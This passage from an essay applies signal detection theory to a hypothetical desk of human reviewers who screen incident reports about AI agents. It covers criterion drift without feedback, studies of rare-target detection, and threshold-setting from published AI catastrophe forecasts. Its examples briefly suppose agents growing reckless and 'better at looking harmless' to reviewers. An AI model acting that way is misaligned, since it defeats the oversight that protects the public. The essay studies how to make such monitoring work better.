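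This assumes that the desk at least finds out which alarms were false, which it doesn't when the alarms are about catastrophe. Reviewers who counted every uneventful alarm as false would raise the criterion after hits too. At a criterion of 1 this would hardly matter, since only about 8 of the year's 165 alarms are hits. At a criterion of 3, more than half of the alarms are hits, and the criterion would rise from 3 to 4 in about 27,000 reports instead of 140,000.

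### A leak stops the climb in an arbitrary place

The leak that stabilized learning from rewards also works here. Suppose the criterion slips back a little toward a neutral point on every case, and let that point be 1, halfway between the two averages:

c(next) = 1 + γ × (c(now) − 1) + Δ × (1 after a false alarm, 0 otherwise)

The criterion rests where the pull back equals the average push from false alarms:

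(1 − γ) × (c − 1) = Δ × (1 − p) × F(c)

The left side grows as c rises and the right side shrinks, so they meet at exactly one point. For the review desk, that point depends on the leak factor γ and the step Δ as follows:

| Leak factor | Step | Resting criterion | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 1.13 | 19% |
| 0.99 | 0.05 | 1.40 | 27% |
| 0.999 | 0.05 | 2.04 | 51% |
| 0.9999 | 0.05 | 2.70 | 76% |

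The drift has stopped, but the criterion isn't calibrated to the cost of a miss or to the scores of dangerous reports, because neither appears in the equation. A desk watching for leaked passwords and a desk watching for catastrophes that could end civilization would settle at the same criterion if their reviewers forgot at the same rate and took steps of the same size. If the average score of dangerous reports fell from 2 to 1.5, perhaps because agents had become better at looking harmless, a criterion that had settled at 1.40 would stay there while the miss rate rose from 27% to 46%.

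Someone could choose the leak, the step and the neutral point so that the criterion settled at a good value. But they would need to know that value first, and they couldn't get it from the learning rule.

The matching-law rule needs no input from errors, but it still fails, mainly because signals are rare. Reviewers might supply the rewards it needs by counting every report they file without raising an alarm as a success. With the criterion at 1, they would then credit themselves with about 835 successful filings a year and about 8 successful alarms. With normal distributions and the rule's constant a at 0.7, the upward steps outweigh the downward ones at any criterion the desk might plausibly start from. Finding the misses would barely help, since at most 10 of the filed reports could be misses.

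### Guessing the missing outcomes

Reviewers may also suspect that some of the reports they filed were dangerous, and adjust for it. In 2008, Ghaffarzadegan, in *Effect of Conditional Feedback on Learning*, built a simulation in which the observer makes exactly this kind of guess. The simulated observer moves its criterion only after what it takes to be an error, and moves it toward the score of the case it got wrong:

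change in c = (x − c) / τ

Here x is the score and τ sets how slowly the observer learns. With τ at 50 and the criterion at 1, a harmless report that scores 2 raises the criterion by 0.02, while one that scores 1.1 raises it by 0.002. A correct decision earns 1 point and an error loses 1. In the basic run, half the cases are signals and d' is 1, so the best criterion is 0.5. The observer's criterion starts far too low, at −2, and with full feedback it reaches about 0.5 within a few hundred cases.

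The simulation then hides the truth about every unflagged case. The observer instead assumes that a fixed share of them were misses. Ghaffarzadegan calls this share p, but since p already stands for the base rate, call it q. The observer credits itself with the average payoff it believes an unflagged case has earned:

perceived payoff = (1 − q) × 1 + q × (−1) = 1 − 2q

The larger the share of unflagged cases the observer believes are misses, the more it lowers its criterion. If it thinks that 10% are misses, each unflagged case lowers the criterion by about a tenth as much as a known miss with the same score would.

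When q is 0, the observer believes that all its silences were correct. Only false alarms move the criterion, so it climbs past the best value until false alarms have almost stopped. This is the same one-way drift as before, except that the steps are smaller when the false alarm was a close call. When q is 1, the observer treats every silence as an error and ends up with a criterion that is much too low. Values of q in between produce final criteria across the whole range between these extremes, including the best one. So an observer can avoid the bias without seeing any misses if it happens to hold the right belief about how many there are.

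To choose q well, an observer would want to know what share of its unflagged cases were misses. At the best criterion in Ghaffarzadegan's simulation, this share is about 31%. At the review desk, it is 0.2% with the criterion at 1 and 0.8% with the criterion at 3. The desk catches most dangerous reports at the first setting and misses most of them at the second, though the shares differ by only 0.6 percentage points. The right value of q also changes whenever the criterion moves, so even a correct guess would not stay correct.

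Investigators can't tell from the alarms alone how many dangerous reports the desk missed. If they confirm 8 hits in a year, there may have been 10 dangerous reports, of which the desk caught 80%, or 80, of which it caught 10%. The record of alarms could look the same in both cases. The only direct way to tell is to investigate some of the reports the desk filed without raising an alarm.

Machine-learning systems have the same problem. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) studies decision-makers, such as lenders and bail judges, who learn outcomes only for the people they accept or release. The paper calls it naive to retrain a model only on the cases it accepted. In a small example, all the cases the model accepts have the same feature and the same outcome, so its data contain nothing about anyone else. An automated monitor retrained only on its investigated alarms would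 also have this problem. If it stopped flagging some type of report, that type would drop out of its training data, and the data could not reveal the mistake.

### Do people count silence as success?

The simulation shows what would happen if people assumed that their unflagged cases were harmless. *Constructivist Coding*, a 2007 paper by Elwin, Juslin and colleagues, tested experimentally whether people do this. According to Ghaffarzadegan's summary, 64 people used four numerical clues of unequal importance to predict whether companies would make a profit, and half the companies were profitable. Choosing a company corresponds to raising the alarm, and a profitable company corresponds to a signal.

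One group of 32 people trained on 120 companies and learned every outcome. The other 32 trained on 240 companies but learned the outcome only for those they chose. Both groups then judged 60 more companies without feedback. The group with full feedback chose 52% of them, close to the true share of profitable companies, while the group with one-sided feedback chose 33%. The 95% confidence intervals (44–60% and 26–41%) don't overlap.

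The experimenters called their explanation for this constructivist coding. When people don't see an outcome, they store the one they believe occurred. Someone who rejects a company expects it to be unprofitable, so they remember it as unprofitable and the rejection as correct. A model that coded every rejected company this way predicted selection rates of 48% and 34%, close to the two groups' actual rates.

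Yet the same paper concluded that one-sided feedback did not impair performance. The two findings are compatible because accuracy changes little when the criterion moves a moderate distance from its best position. Suppose d' is 1 and half the cases are signals:

| | Criterion 0.5 | Criterion 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cases chosen | 50% | 33% |
| Correct decisions | 69% | 67% |
| False-alarm rate | 31% | 16% |
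| Miss rate | 31% | 50% |

In a hypothetical example, moving the criterion far enough to cut the selection rate from 50% to 33% lowers accuracy by only two percentage points, because the drop in false alarms nearly makes up for the extra misses. An experiment with 32 people in each group could easily fail to detect such a small loss. The group with one-sided feedback had also trained on twice as many companies, which may have helped its members learn what the clues meant.

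For someone picking companies, passing over a good one is no worse than choosing a bad one, so "not impaired" is a fair description. At the review desk, a miss is much worse than a false alarm, so a rise in the miss rate from 31% to 50% would be a serious failure even if overall accuracy had stayed the same.

It is less certain that people treat every unflagged case as correct. Ghaffarzadegan ran thousands of simulations to see which observers would end up flagging between 30% and 36% of cases, as the group with one-sided feedback did. One observer that matched had a d' of 1.5 and assumed no misses, another had a d' of 0.5 and assumed that 10% of unflagged cases were misses, and a third had a d' of 0.25 and assumed 15%. The three also learned at different speeds. With three adjustable numbers and one result to match, a good fit is weak evidence for any particular combination. But all the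 observers that matched assumed too few misses, so the experiment suggests that people underestimate them. In later experiments on learning from selective feedback, many people seemed to fill in the missing outcomes, while nearly as many seemed to allow for how the sample had been selected.

### When signals are rare, the results change

In the 2007 experiment, half the cases were signals, a much higher share than in a search for rare dangers. Stewart, Mumpower and Holzworth (2012), in *Learning to Make Selection and Detection Decisions*, repeated the comparison with base rates of 20%, 50% and 80%. At the two higher base rates, people with one-sided feedback again made fewer positive decisions than people with full feedback. At 20%, they reached about the same rate of positive decisions, but more slowly. Full feedback led to the best performance overall, though its advantage was small after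 300 training cases.

Another group received partial feedback, which worked nearly as well as full feedback at base rates of 50% and 80%. At the same base rates, one-sided feedback still led to too few positive decisions. This suggests that the bias came more from which outcomes were missing than from how many.

*Detection and Selection Decisions with Conditional Feedback* (2018) used a task closer to the review desk's work. Participants played security staff who decided which passengers to search and learned nothing about those they let through. When targets were moderately or very common, this one-sided feedback again led to fewer searches than full feedback. When only 10% of passengers were targets, it led to more. The paper describes this as a more exploratory strategy but acknowledges that a single explanation may not cover all its results.

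This is the best evidence that one-sided feedback does not always make people raise the alarm less. People may search more when signals are rare because searching is the only way to learn anything. If so, curiosity could counteract the drift toward fewer alarms, at least where a search costs little. Halting a model's deployment costs a lot, so reviewers would be less free to raise an alarm just to see what they would find.

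But an observer whose criterion only rises could produce the same pattern in a short experiment. Suppose the observer starts with a criterion of 0 and raises it by 0.05 after each false alarm, with d' at 2. With full feedback and equal steps after both kinds of error, the criterion would settle at 1 if half the cases were signals, and at about 1.7 if a tenth were. An observer who never sees a miss would pass these points after about 140 and 260 cases. If the experiment stopped at 200 cases, this observer would raise too few alarms at the high base rate and too many at the low one, though the criterion would still be rising in both conditions. An experiment that ran for thousands of cases at a low base rate could show which explanation is right. The base rate at the review desk is 1% or less, and even the 2018 results do not come from rates near that.

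### Learning to detect attacks

An earlier simulation shows how changing which errors are visible can change which policy looks better. *Integrating Judgment and Outcome Decomposition* (Martinez-Moyano, Rich and colleagues, 2006) modeled judges who watched for attacks on computer systems and learned from the outcomes. About 10% of events were attacks, and judges lost 10 points for a missed attack and 1 for a false alarm. Unlike the review desk, these judges found out about every miss.

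| | Fixed criterion | Criterion adjusted after outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks caught, out of 40 | 26 | 31 |
| Attacks missed | 14 | 9 |
| False alarms, out of 359 harmless events | 190 | 243 |
| Points lost | 330 | 333 |

The judges who adjusted their criterion caught 78% of attacks instead of 65%. Under the simulation's payoffs, though, they gained nothing, because the harm from 53 extra false alarms slightly outweighed the benefit of catching five more attacks. When Martinez-Moyano and colleagues gave the judges perfect information, the right weights for each clue and perfect consistency, those who adjusted their criterion did worse, catching 37 attacks with 170 false alarms, compared with 39 and 162 when the criterion was left alone. Seeing every miss therefore doesn't guarantee a good criterion.

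Hiding the misses would still distort the comparison. An organization that saw only its false alarms would count 190 errors under the fixed criterion and 243 under the adjusted one. It would conclude that judges using the adjusted criterion were doing a much worse job, although they caught more attacks and the two policies lost almost the same number of points. If each missed attack deducted 100 points instead of 10, the adjusted criterion would be clearly better (1,143 points lost against 1,590), but the organization would still prefer the fixed one.

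Hits reveal something about hidden misses, because the number of dangerous reports doesn't depend on the criterion and every additional hit therefore means one fewer miss. Suppose a desk kept a score by adding the harm each confirmed hit prevented, subtracting the loss from each false alarm and counting silence as zero. Its total would differ from the true payoff only by a constant, the harm that would result if it never raised the alarm, so both would be highest at the same criterion. The desk could therefore look for the best criterion by hill climbing without ever seeing a miss, as long as it sometimes lowered the criterion to see what it found.

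This search would be slow and laborious for the review desk. Lowering the criterion from 2 to 1 for a year would raise expected hits from 5 to about 8 and add more than 130 false alarms. Chance alone could easily produce a difference of three hits between two years, so the desk would need many such years to learn much. It would also need to know how much harm each hit had prevented, and it has no confirmed hits for catastrophes.

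## How a criterion moves with no outcome feedback at all

People watching for catastrophe may never learn whether any of their alarms was right. The learning rules described so far would then not move their criterion, because each rule needs an outcome or at least a guess at one. Yet people's criteria move even in experiments without feedback, because people react to the cases they see and to how often they say yes.

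### A starting value and two corrections

The best-known account of how a criterion moves without feedback comes from Treisman and Williams (1984), in *A Theory of Criterion Setting With an Application to Sequential Dependencies*. They set out to explain why people's answers in hearing and vision experiments depend on earlier trials, even when the trials are unrelated and nobody tells them which answers were right. They proposed that this dependence, which most researchers had treated as a nuisance, comes from a system that keeps the criterion in a useful place.

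In their theory, a long-term process first sets a starting value using the instructions, what the observer knows about payoffs and how common signals are, and the criterion used in similar earlier tasks. Two short-term processes then adjust the criterion after every case.

One of them, tracking, follows the expected probability of a signal. Outside the laboratory signals tend to cluster, so a predator that has just glimpsed prey has a better chance than usual of glimpsing it again. Tracking therefore lowers the criterion after an alarm and raises it after silence. The other process, stabilizing, centers the criterion on recent evidence. An observer who keeps saying yes has probably set the criterion too low to separate the cases, so each case pulls the criterion toward its own score, and a distant score pulls harder:

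criterion = starting value + sum of tracking traces + sum of stabilizing traces

tracking trace = −A after an alarm, +A after silence

stabilizing trace = B × (score − criterion)

Each case leaves traces that shrink by a fixed amount per case until they are gone. Tracking traces are usually large and brief. In Treisman and Williams's first experiment, the effect of a response typically lasted three trials. Stabilizing traces are smaller but last longer, so they have more influence on the criterion's position over a long series.

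This ten-report example shows what stabilizing does when the evidence slowly rises. Suppose a filter removes the clear-cut reports, so a reviewer sees only those near her criterion, which starts at 1. B is 0.5, which is unrealistically large but keeps the example short. The traces don't fade within the ten reports. The example leaves out tracking, whose effects would mostly cancel here because alarms and silences alternate.

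| Report | Score | Her criterion | Her decision | Decision with the criterion fixed at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 | 1.00 | No alarm | No alarm |
| 2 | 1.3 | 0.85 | Alarm | Alarm |
| 3 | 0.9 | 1.08 | No alarm | No alarm |
| 4 | 1.5 | 0.99 | Alarm | Alarm |
| 5 | 1.1 | 1.24 | No alarm | Alarm |
| 6 | 1.7 | 1.17 | Alarm | Alarm |
| 7 | 1.3 | 1.44 | No alarm | Alarm |
| 8 | 1.9 | 1.37 | Alarm | Alarm |
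| 9 | 1.5 | 1.63 | No alarm | Alarm |
| 10 | 2.1 | 1.57 | Alarm | Alarm |

The reviewer raises the alarm on every second report throughout, so her alarm rate doesn't show that the reports have become more serious. Reports 4 and 9 have the same score, but she raises the alarm only on report 4. With a fixed criterion, she would have raised eight alarms instead of five.

In the full theory, the traces fade, so the criterion moves part of the way back to its starting value. But the starting value depends on the criterion's values in earlier sessions, so if the criterion stays high for long enough, that higher value can become the new starting value.

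One of Treisman and Williams's experiments shows how far a criterion can move this way. Four people listened for a faint tone in white noise, expecting to hear it on about half of the trials. In the first block of each session, the tone was always present. In every later block, it grew fainter over the first five trials and then disappeared, though nobody told the listeners. Three of the four still reported a tone on close to half of the trials. The instructions had given them a rate to aim for, so stabilizing may not fully explain the result. Treisman and Williams also review an older experiment with no such target, in which listeners labeled tones loud or soft without feedback. When the share of loud tones rose from 10% to 90%, the share of "loud" answers rose only from 52% to 60%. People who detect signals in a familiar task, against a steady background, shift their criterion with the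 base rate much more sensibly. Treisman and Williams attribute this to people trusting their starting value and relying less on the short-term corrections.

If upward and downward pulls have equal weight, stabilizing settles the criterion at the average of all the evidence, which is the base rate times d'. At the invented review desk, with a base rate of 1% and d' of 2, the criterion would settle at 0.02, and about half of all reports would raise the alarm. An observer watching for something rare therefore needs unequal pulls. Treisman and Williams calculate that, when nearly everything is noise, holding the false-alarm rate at 5% requires downward pulls to have one-eightieth the weight of upward ones. For the desk's criterion to settle at 1, downward pulls would need about one-twelfth the weight. But unequal pulls fix only the share of cases that set off the alarm, so the criterion can still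 move. If every harmless report scored 0.5 higher, the criterion would settle about 0.5 higher too.

### Rare targets widen the category

The same process should lower the criterion when signals become rare, because the average evidence falls. Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, found this in seven studies without telling participants whether they were right. In the first, 21 students saw 1,000 dots, one at a time, ranging from very purple to very blue, and decided whether each was blue. For one group, half the dots came from the blue end of the range throughout. For the other, the share was 50% for the first 200 dots, then fell in steps and stayed at 6% from dot 351 onward. By the end, the second group was calling dots blue that it had earlier said were not. The first group's judgments of the same dots did not change.

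The effect survived several attempts to remove it:

| Change to the procedure | Students | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Told that blue dots would definitely become rarer | 39 | Category still widened |
| Told to be consistent, some with a $10 bonus for the five most consistent | 91 | Category still widened |
| Share of blue dots dropped abruptly | 37 | Same as a gradual drop |
| Share of blue dots rose from 6% to 50% | 22 | Category narrowed |

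In the study of consistency, based on the statistical model's coefficients, the effect was about 30% smaller for students with both the instruction and the bonus than for students with neither. The instruction alone did not reduce it.

The other two studies used judgments closer to those made at a review desk. In one, 48 students began to see more neutral faces as threatening when threatening faces became rare. In the other, 84 students acted as an ethics board and read 240 proposals for experiments. One proposal was to give people a plant that causes itching and describe it to them as a remedy for itching. When the share of clearly unethical proposals fell from a third to about 4%, the students rejected more of the ambiguous ones.

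Tracking would have pushed the criterion the other way, since people say "not blue" more often when blue dots are rare. Recent evidence had the stronger effect in these tasks, but the shift was far from complete, because people still rejected dots that were clearly purple.

### Feedback reverses the direction

These results seemed to contradict many studies of searches for rare targets. Baggage screeners and radiologists miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, mainly because their criterion rises. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, suspected that feedback explained the difference, because most of the search experiments had given feedback and the dot experiments had not.

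In one online study, 60 people judged whether dots were blue, and 51 gave usable data. Each person did 600 trials with feedback after every answer and 600 without. In each set, half the dots came from the blue end of the color range for the first 200 trials, then 10% did for the remaining 400. Once blue dots were rare, people became less likely to call a given dot blue when they got feedback and more likely to when they didn't. Their ability to tell the colors apart barely changed. In a pilot experiment, the standardized size of the shift (Cohen's d) was 1.2 toward strictness with feedback and 0.6 toward leniency without it, so the shift was about twice as large with feedback.

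Lyu and colleagues think that people try to correct whichever imbalance they can see. Suppose d' is 2 and the criterion stays at 1 during the 400 trials with rare targets. The observer would make about 57 false alarms and 6 misses. With feedback, the obvious correction is to say "yes" less often. Without feedback, the observer notices only a long run of "no" answers and may conclude that the criterion has become too strict, when the targets have become rarer. The observer would then lower the criterion, which is the wrong direction if both kinds of error are equally bad.

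A second experiment, in which 48 people sorted rounded shapes from bumpy ones, mostly repeated the result. But people who had done the trials with feedback first kept the strict criterion they had just learned instead of becoming more lenient afterward.

### The reversal is fragile

When researchers moved to medical images, strictness with feedback reappeared reliably and leniency without it did not. Wolfe (2022), in *How one block of trials influences the next*, collected judgments from 803 people on a phone app, who decided whether pictures of skin showed a melanoma or a harmless mole. In each block of 80 pictures, either 50% or 20% were melanomas. Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe (2025), in *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, compared 25 novices with 21 experts, mostly laboratory technologists, who looked for abnormal white blood cells that often indicate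 leukemia. The share of these cells fell from 50% to 20%. The table gives the criterion in the trials without feedback, measured from the midpoint between signal and noise, so that positive values are strict:

| Group | Criterion at 50% | Criterion at 20% | p-value of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melanoma raters | 0.34 | 0.31 | 0.47 |
| Cell novices, no feedback yet | 0.04 | −0.09 | 0.33 |
| Cell novices, after feedback | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.84 |
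| Cell experts, no feedback yet | 0.37 | 0.31 | 0.58 |
| Cell experts, after feedback | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.65 |

Four of the five changes are toward leniency, but none is statistically significant. The cell study had only 9 to 13 people in each group, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect. The melanoma study was much larger, so it is better evidence that the shift there was tiny. With feedback, all of these groups became stricter when targets were rare, though the cell experts shifted less than the novices.

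*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications on visual search. Here too, rare targets made searchers stricter, by 1.8 standard deviations on average. Feedback after every trial enlarged the shift by nearly 1 standard deviation, so a sizable shift remained without it. Smaller studies reported larger effects, which suggests that the published average is too high. Feedback given only as a summary after each block of trials had no reliable effect, but all of those estimates came from a single publication.

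*The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change* (Cox, May 2026) found a shift toward leniency in a search task without feedback. People looked for a letter T among Ls, with targets on 80% or 20% of trials. The 106 people who got feedback missed more targets when targets were rare. The other 98, who got none, missed rare targets about as often as common ones but raised more false alarms when targets were rare.

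Beliefs about the base rate probably explain some of this variety. Lyu and colleagues' review of earlier work notes that people who know targets are rare become stricter even without feedback. In one such study, experimenters told novices and experts the base rate before each block, and both groups raised their criterion when the rate was low. Yet the students whom Levari and colleagues warned about the blue dots still became more lenient. Those students knew the direction of the change but not its size, and "blue" has no official boundary that they could have kept using.

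In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, rewarding targets unequally also reduced the tendency to miss rare ones, but did not eliminate or reverse it. *The joint effect of feedback order and reward schemes* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) added rewards to the comparison of trials with and without feedback.

In Wolfe's study, people became stricter after a block with feedback and few melanomas, and more lenient after a block with feedback and many. The effect did not fade even when the blocks were a day or more apart. Blocks without feedback had no clear effect on the next block. Reviewers who train on simulated incidents with known answers might therefore carry the criterion they learned there into work where they get no feedback. In the cell study, the experts were already strict before they received any feedback, perhaps because abnormal cells are rare in their daily work.

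### Learning the base rate from one's own confidence

An observer without feedback can also try to estimate how common signals are. Zylberberg, Wolpert and Shadlen showed in 2018 that people can do this. Their participants judged which way a cloud of moving dots was drifting. Most clouds drifted left in some blocks and right in others, but nobody told the participants this or whether their answers were correct. They gradually favored the more common direction, and their accuracy improved. The researchers concluded that people learned which direction was more common from how confident they would have been if both had been equally likely.

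Suppose a reviewer reads a report with a score of 2. With d' at 2, that score is about 7.4 times as likely from a dangerous report as from a harmless one. If she had thought the two equally common, she would be 88% confident that the report was dangerous. If she already believes that only 1% are dangerous, she is only 7% confident. To learn the base rate, she should use the 7.4 ratio rather than the 7%, because the 7% already includes her belief that danger is rare and using it as new evidence would count that belief twice.

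This kind of learning works best when signals are common and most cases are clear. If a fifth of cases are signals, an observer with a d' of 4 and a criterion halfway between the signal and noise averages says yes to 21% of cases, which is close to the true base rate of 20%. With a d' of 2, the observer would say yes to 30%.

When signals are rare and cases are ambiguous, counting one's own decisions can reinforce an error. Suppose the reviewer starts with her criterion at 1 and takes her share of alarms as the base rate. She then adopts the criterion that would minimize errors at that rate, and repeats this after each long run of reports:

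| Round | Criterion | Alarms per 1,000 reports | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 165 | 16% |
| 2 | 1.8 | 41 | 42% |
| 3 | 2.6 | 8 | 72% |
| 4 | 3.4 | 1 | 92% |

The true base rate stays at 1%, but the reviewer overestimates it at first. Each time she raises her criterion, she sounds fewer alarms, takes this as evidence that danger is rarer than she thought, and raises the criterion again. By the fifth round she would almost never sound the alarm. This drift requires no feedback, and unlike the one-way drift from false alarms, it does not slow down as it passes the criterion that produces the fewest errors.

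Using graded confidence instead of yes-or-no decisions avoids the runaway, but she learns little from it when the base rate is this low. Even the best possible estimate from 1,000 scores would have a standard error of about 0.8 percentage points, nearly as large as the 1% she is trying to estimate. She would also need to know what scores dangerous reports tend to get. If she estimated the base rate from the average score, and harmless reports began to score 0.1 higher on average, her estimate would jump from 1% to about 6%.

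Her confidence may also be wrong from the start. *The Impact of Feedback on Perceptual Decision-Making and Metacognition* compared people who got feedback after every trial with people who got none, using 518 participants. Feedback did not make them better at the task, even after seven days of training, but it reduced their bias toward one response and brought their confidence closer to their accuracy. People without feedback therefore have to learn from uncorrected confidence. The decisions they are least sure of may also influence later ones the most. *Reinforcement biases subsequent perceptual decisions when confidence is low* found in data from mice, rats and humans that rewards biased later choices specifically when the rewarded decision had been difficult. Those subjects saw outcomes, so the finding only suggests that ambiguous cases would also move a criterion most when nobody sees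 any.

### A prediction for reports about AI

These are laboratory results on simple judgments. Most participants looked at dots, letters, faces or single cells, often for an hour or less, and their misses harmed nobody. None of them read long incident reports, worked in a team or had to defend an alarm that halted a product. The results support a prediction only for reviewers who see no outcomes, have no fixed standard for what counts as dangerous and don't hold a firm belief about the base rate. Their criterion should rise as incidents become more frequent or more severe, and fall as incidents become rarer.

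Suppose AI agents become more reckless, and harmless reports score 0.5 higher on average as a result. If the desk's criterion rises with them from 1 to 1.5, the desk will raise about as many alarms as before. If dangerous reports also score 0.5 higher, the miss rate stays at 16%, and the higher criterion is the right one. If dangerous reports score the same as before, the miss rate rises to 31%. Reviewers without outcomes can't easily tell which has happened, because nearly all the reports they see are harmless in either case. This is one way people could get used to warning signs, as the skeptics worry, though the skeptics were thinking of the public, not trained reviewers.

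Suppose developers fix the worst behavior and serious reports become rare. Reviewers may begin to raise the alarm over reports they would once have set aside. This should reduce misses, but it also hides progress. Levari and colleagues suggest that organizations may fail to recognize their success because they judge each new case against the milder ones around it. A company that sees a steady number of alarms each month might conclude that its fixes haven't worked, or that its reviewers have become too nervous to be useful.

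The second half of the prediction is weaker than the first, because few real desks work without any feedback. Wolfe gives the example of airport screeners, who open suspicious bags on the spot but probably never learn about the weapons they miss. *When experience does not promote expertise*, which tested security professionals on fake IDs, notes that feedback on every decision would be impossible, since nobody would need a human screener if the truth were already known. A review desk that investigates its alarms is in a similar position. As serious reports became rarer, most of its investigations would find a false alarm, which would raise the criterion, while the milder stream of reports would lower it. Experiments that give either full feedback or none cannot show which effect would be stronger. Reviewers who are convinced that catastrophes are extremely rare would start out strict in any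 case, and an uneventful year would give them no reason to reconsider.

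## Setting the criterion from probabilities and costs

Reviewers who never see their misses can't learn a good criterion from experience, but someone can calculate one for them without feedback. The calculation depends on d', the base rate and how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. A team that watches for catastrophes has to guess all three, and the resulting criterion changes a great deal with the guesses.

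### From costs to a criterion

Suppose a reviewer has read a report and believes that it is dangerous with probability s. If she files it, she risks a miss, and if she raises the alarm, she risks a false alarm. She should raise the alarm when silence has the higher expected cost:

s × C(miss) > (1 − s) × C(false alarm)

Here C(miss) is how much worse a miss is than a hit, and C(false alarm) is how much worse a false alarm is than a correct rejection. C(miss) therefore depends on how much harm an alarm prevents. If halting deployment would avert only half of catastrophes, C(miss) is half the harm of a catastrophe.

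The reviewer's belief depends on the base rate, p, and on the report's score. The likelihood ratio of a score is how many times as often dangerous reports get that score as harmless ones do. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a report is dangerous, s / (1 − s), equal p / (1 − p) times the likelihood ratio. Putting this into the inequality gives the rule for raising the alarm:

likelihood ratio > ((1 − p) / p) × (C(false alarm) / C(miss))

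Call the right-hand side β. If the scores of harmless and dangerous reports follow normal distributions with the same spread and with averages of 0 and d', the likelihood ratio at score x is e^(d'x − d'²/2). Setting this equal to β and solving for x gives the best criterion:

c = d'/2 + ln(β) / d'

When β is 1, the criterion lies midway between the two averages. It rises as signals become rarer or false alarms become more costly, and it falls as misses become more costly.

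Suppose the review desk again has a d' of 2, but dangerous reports are rarer than before, at 1 in 1,000. The odds of noise to signal are then 999 to 1.

| How many times worse a miss is than a false alarm | β | Best criterion | False-alarm rate | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 1.00 | 16% | 16% |
| 10,000 | 0.1 | −0.15 | 56% | 1.6% |
| 100,000 | 0.01 | −1.30 | 90% | 0.05% |

With a negative criterion, the desk raises the alarm even on reports that look milder than the average harmless one. Two people who agree on everything else would run the desk very differently if one thinks a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm and the other thinks it is 100,000 times as bad.

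Doctors face a milder version of this problem. *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models* suggests asking how many false positives people would tolerate to find one true positive. If finding one ovarian cancer is worth 16 unnecessary operations, surgeons should operate when the risk of cancer exceeds 1 / (1 + 16), or about 6%. Someone more worried about missing a cancer might set the threshold at 1%. The article recommends looking at a range of reasonable thresholds because reliable data on costs are often missing.

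*Enhancing Aviation Security Through the Use of Signal Detection Theory* (Scurich, John and Burns) points out that an organization can also avoid the question by fixing one of the error rates. Suppose the desk has enough staff to investigate one harmless report in ten. That puts the criterion at 1.28, and the desk misses 24% of dangerous reports. But this choice still implies a view about costs. With a base rate of 1 in 1,000, it is the best choice only if a miss is about 570 times as bad as a false alarm, a ratio that the people who set the staffing budget probably never considered.

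### What a factor of ten does

The base rate and the cost ratio enter the formula only through the logarithm of β, so multiplying either by ten lowers the criterion by about ln(10) / d', though for the base rate this holds only while signals are rare. When d' is 2, the criterion drops by 1.15, more than half the distance between the average harmless report and the average dangerous one.

Better evidence makes the guesses matter less. The table shows the false-alarm rate at the best criterion for observers with different sensitivity, again with a base rate of 1 in 1,000:

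| d' | Shift for each factor of ten | Miss 1,000 times as bad | 10,000 times | 100,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.30 | 31% | 96% | almost 100% |
| 2 | 1.15 | 16% | 56% | 90% |
| 3 | 0.77 | 7% | 23% | 51% |
| 4 | 0.58 | 2% | 8% | 20% |

At a d' of 4, people who disagree a hundredfold about costs could still use the same alarm threshold, but few tests are that good. Scurich and colleagues list published values of 0.8 for eyewitness identification, 1.0 for tornado forecasts, 2.0 for a prostate cancer test and 1.5 to 2.7 for polygraphs, and note that studies rarely report values of 3 or more. Nobody has measured d' for reports that might precede an AI catastrophe, because that would require a set of reports that actually preceded one.

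### Forecasts that differ by orders of magnitude

The desk receives 1,000 reports a year, so a base rate of one dangerous report in 1,000 would mean one a year. That is far too many if "dangerous" means that catastrophe would follow. We can get a base rate from published forecasts if we assume that exactly one report precedes each catastrophe. The base rate is then the yearly probability of catastrophe divided by 1,000.

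For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), a panel of experts estimated the probability that, by 2030, AI would cause a catastrophe in which more than 10% of people die within five years. The median estimate was 0.08% if AI progress is slow and 1% if it is rapid. Shendruk's *Stop trusting the extinction math* (2026) quotes Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, as putting the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade much higher, at above 10%.

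The next table spreads each estimate evenly over its period. It keeps d' at 2 and treats a miss as 450,000 times as bad as a false alarm, a ratio chosen so that the middle estimate gives a criterion of 1.

| Estimate | Probability per year | Best criterion | False alarms in a year | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median expert, slow progress | 0.018% | 2.3 | 12 | 60% |
| Median expert, rapid progress | 0.22% | 1.0 | 159 | 16% |
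| Hubinger, taking 10% exactly | 1.05% | 0.2 | 411 | 4% |

The same panel gave estimates more than twelve times apart for the same catastrophe, depending only on how fast AI improves. Hubinger's figure is for human extinction, so his estimate for a catastrophe that kills 10% of people would presumably be even higher. All these forecasts account for the precautions the forecasters expect, but the formula requires the probability of catastrophe if nobody raises the alarm.

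Many well-known estimates don't fit the table because they have no date attached. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists figures from 10–20% for Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, to 99.9% for computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, and warns that people define "doom" differently. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, reanalyzed a 2023 survey in which 1,321 AI researchers estimated the probability that AI causes human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment. The middle 90% of their answers ran from 0% to 70%. Anyone who literally means 0% has an infinite criterion, so no report could make them raise the alarm.

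The researchers' median answer was 5% and their mean was 16.2%. The mean is the right one to use in the formula because expected cost rises in proportion to the probability of catastrophe. A desk that weighted every researcher equally but used the median by mistake would set its criterion about 0.6 too high.

Agreement among AI models is a poor reason to treat the uncertainty as small. Kauk put the survey's question to 241 models and got a median of 10%, with the middle 90% of models between 3.5% and 15.8%. That range would move the criterion by only about 0.75. But 18% of the models' explanations referred to surveys, experts or forecasters, and Kauk thinks it unlikely that the models had reached independent judgments. Their agreement probably reflects shared training data.

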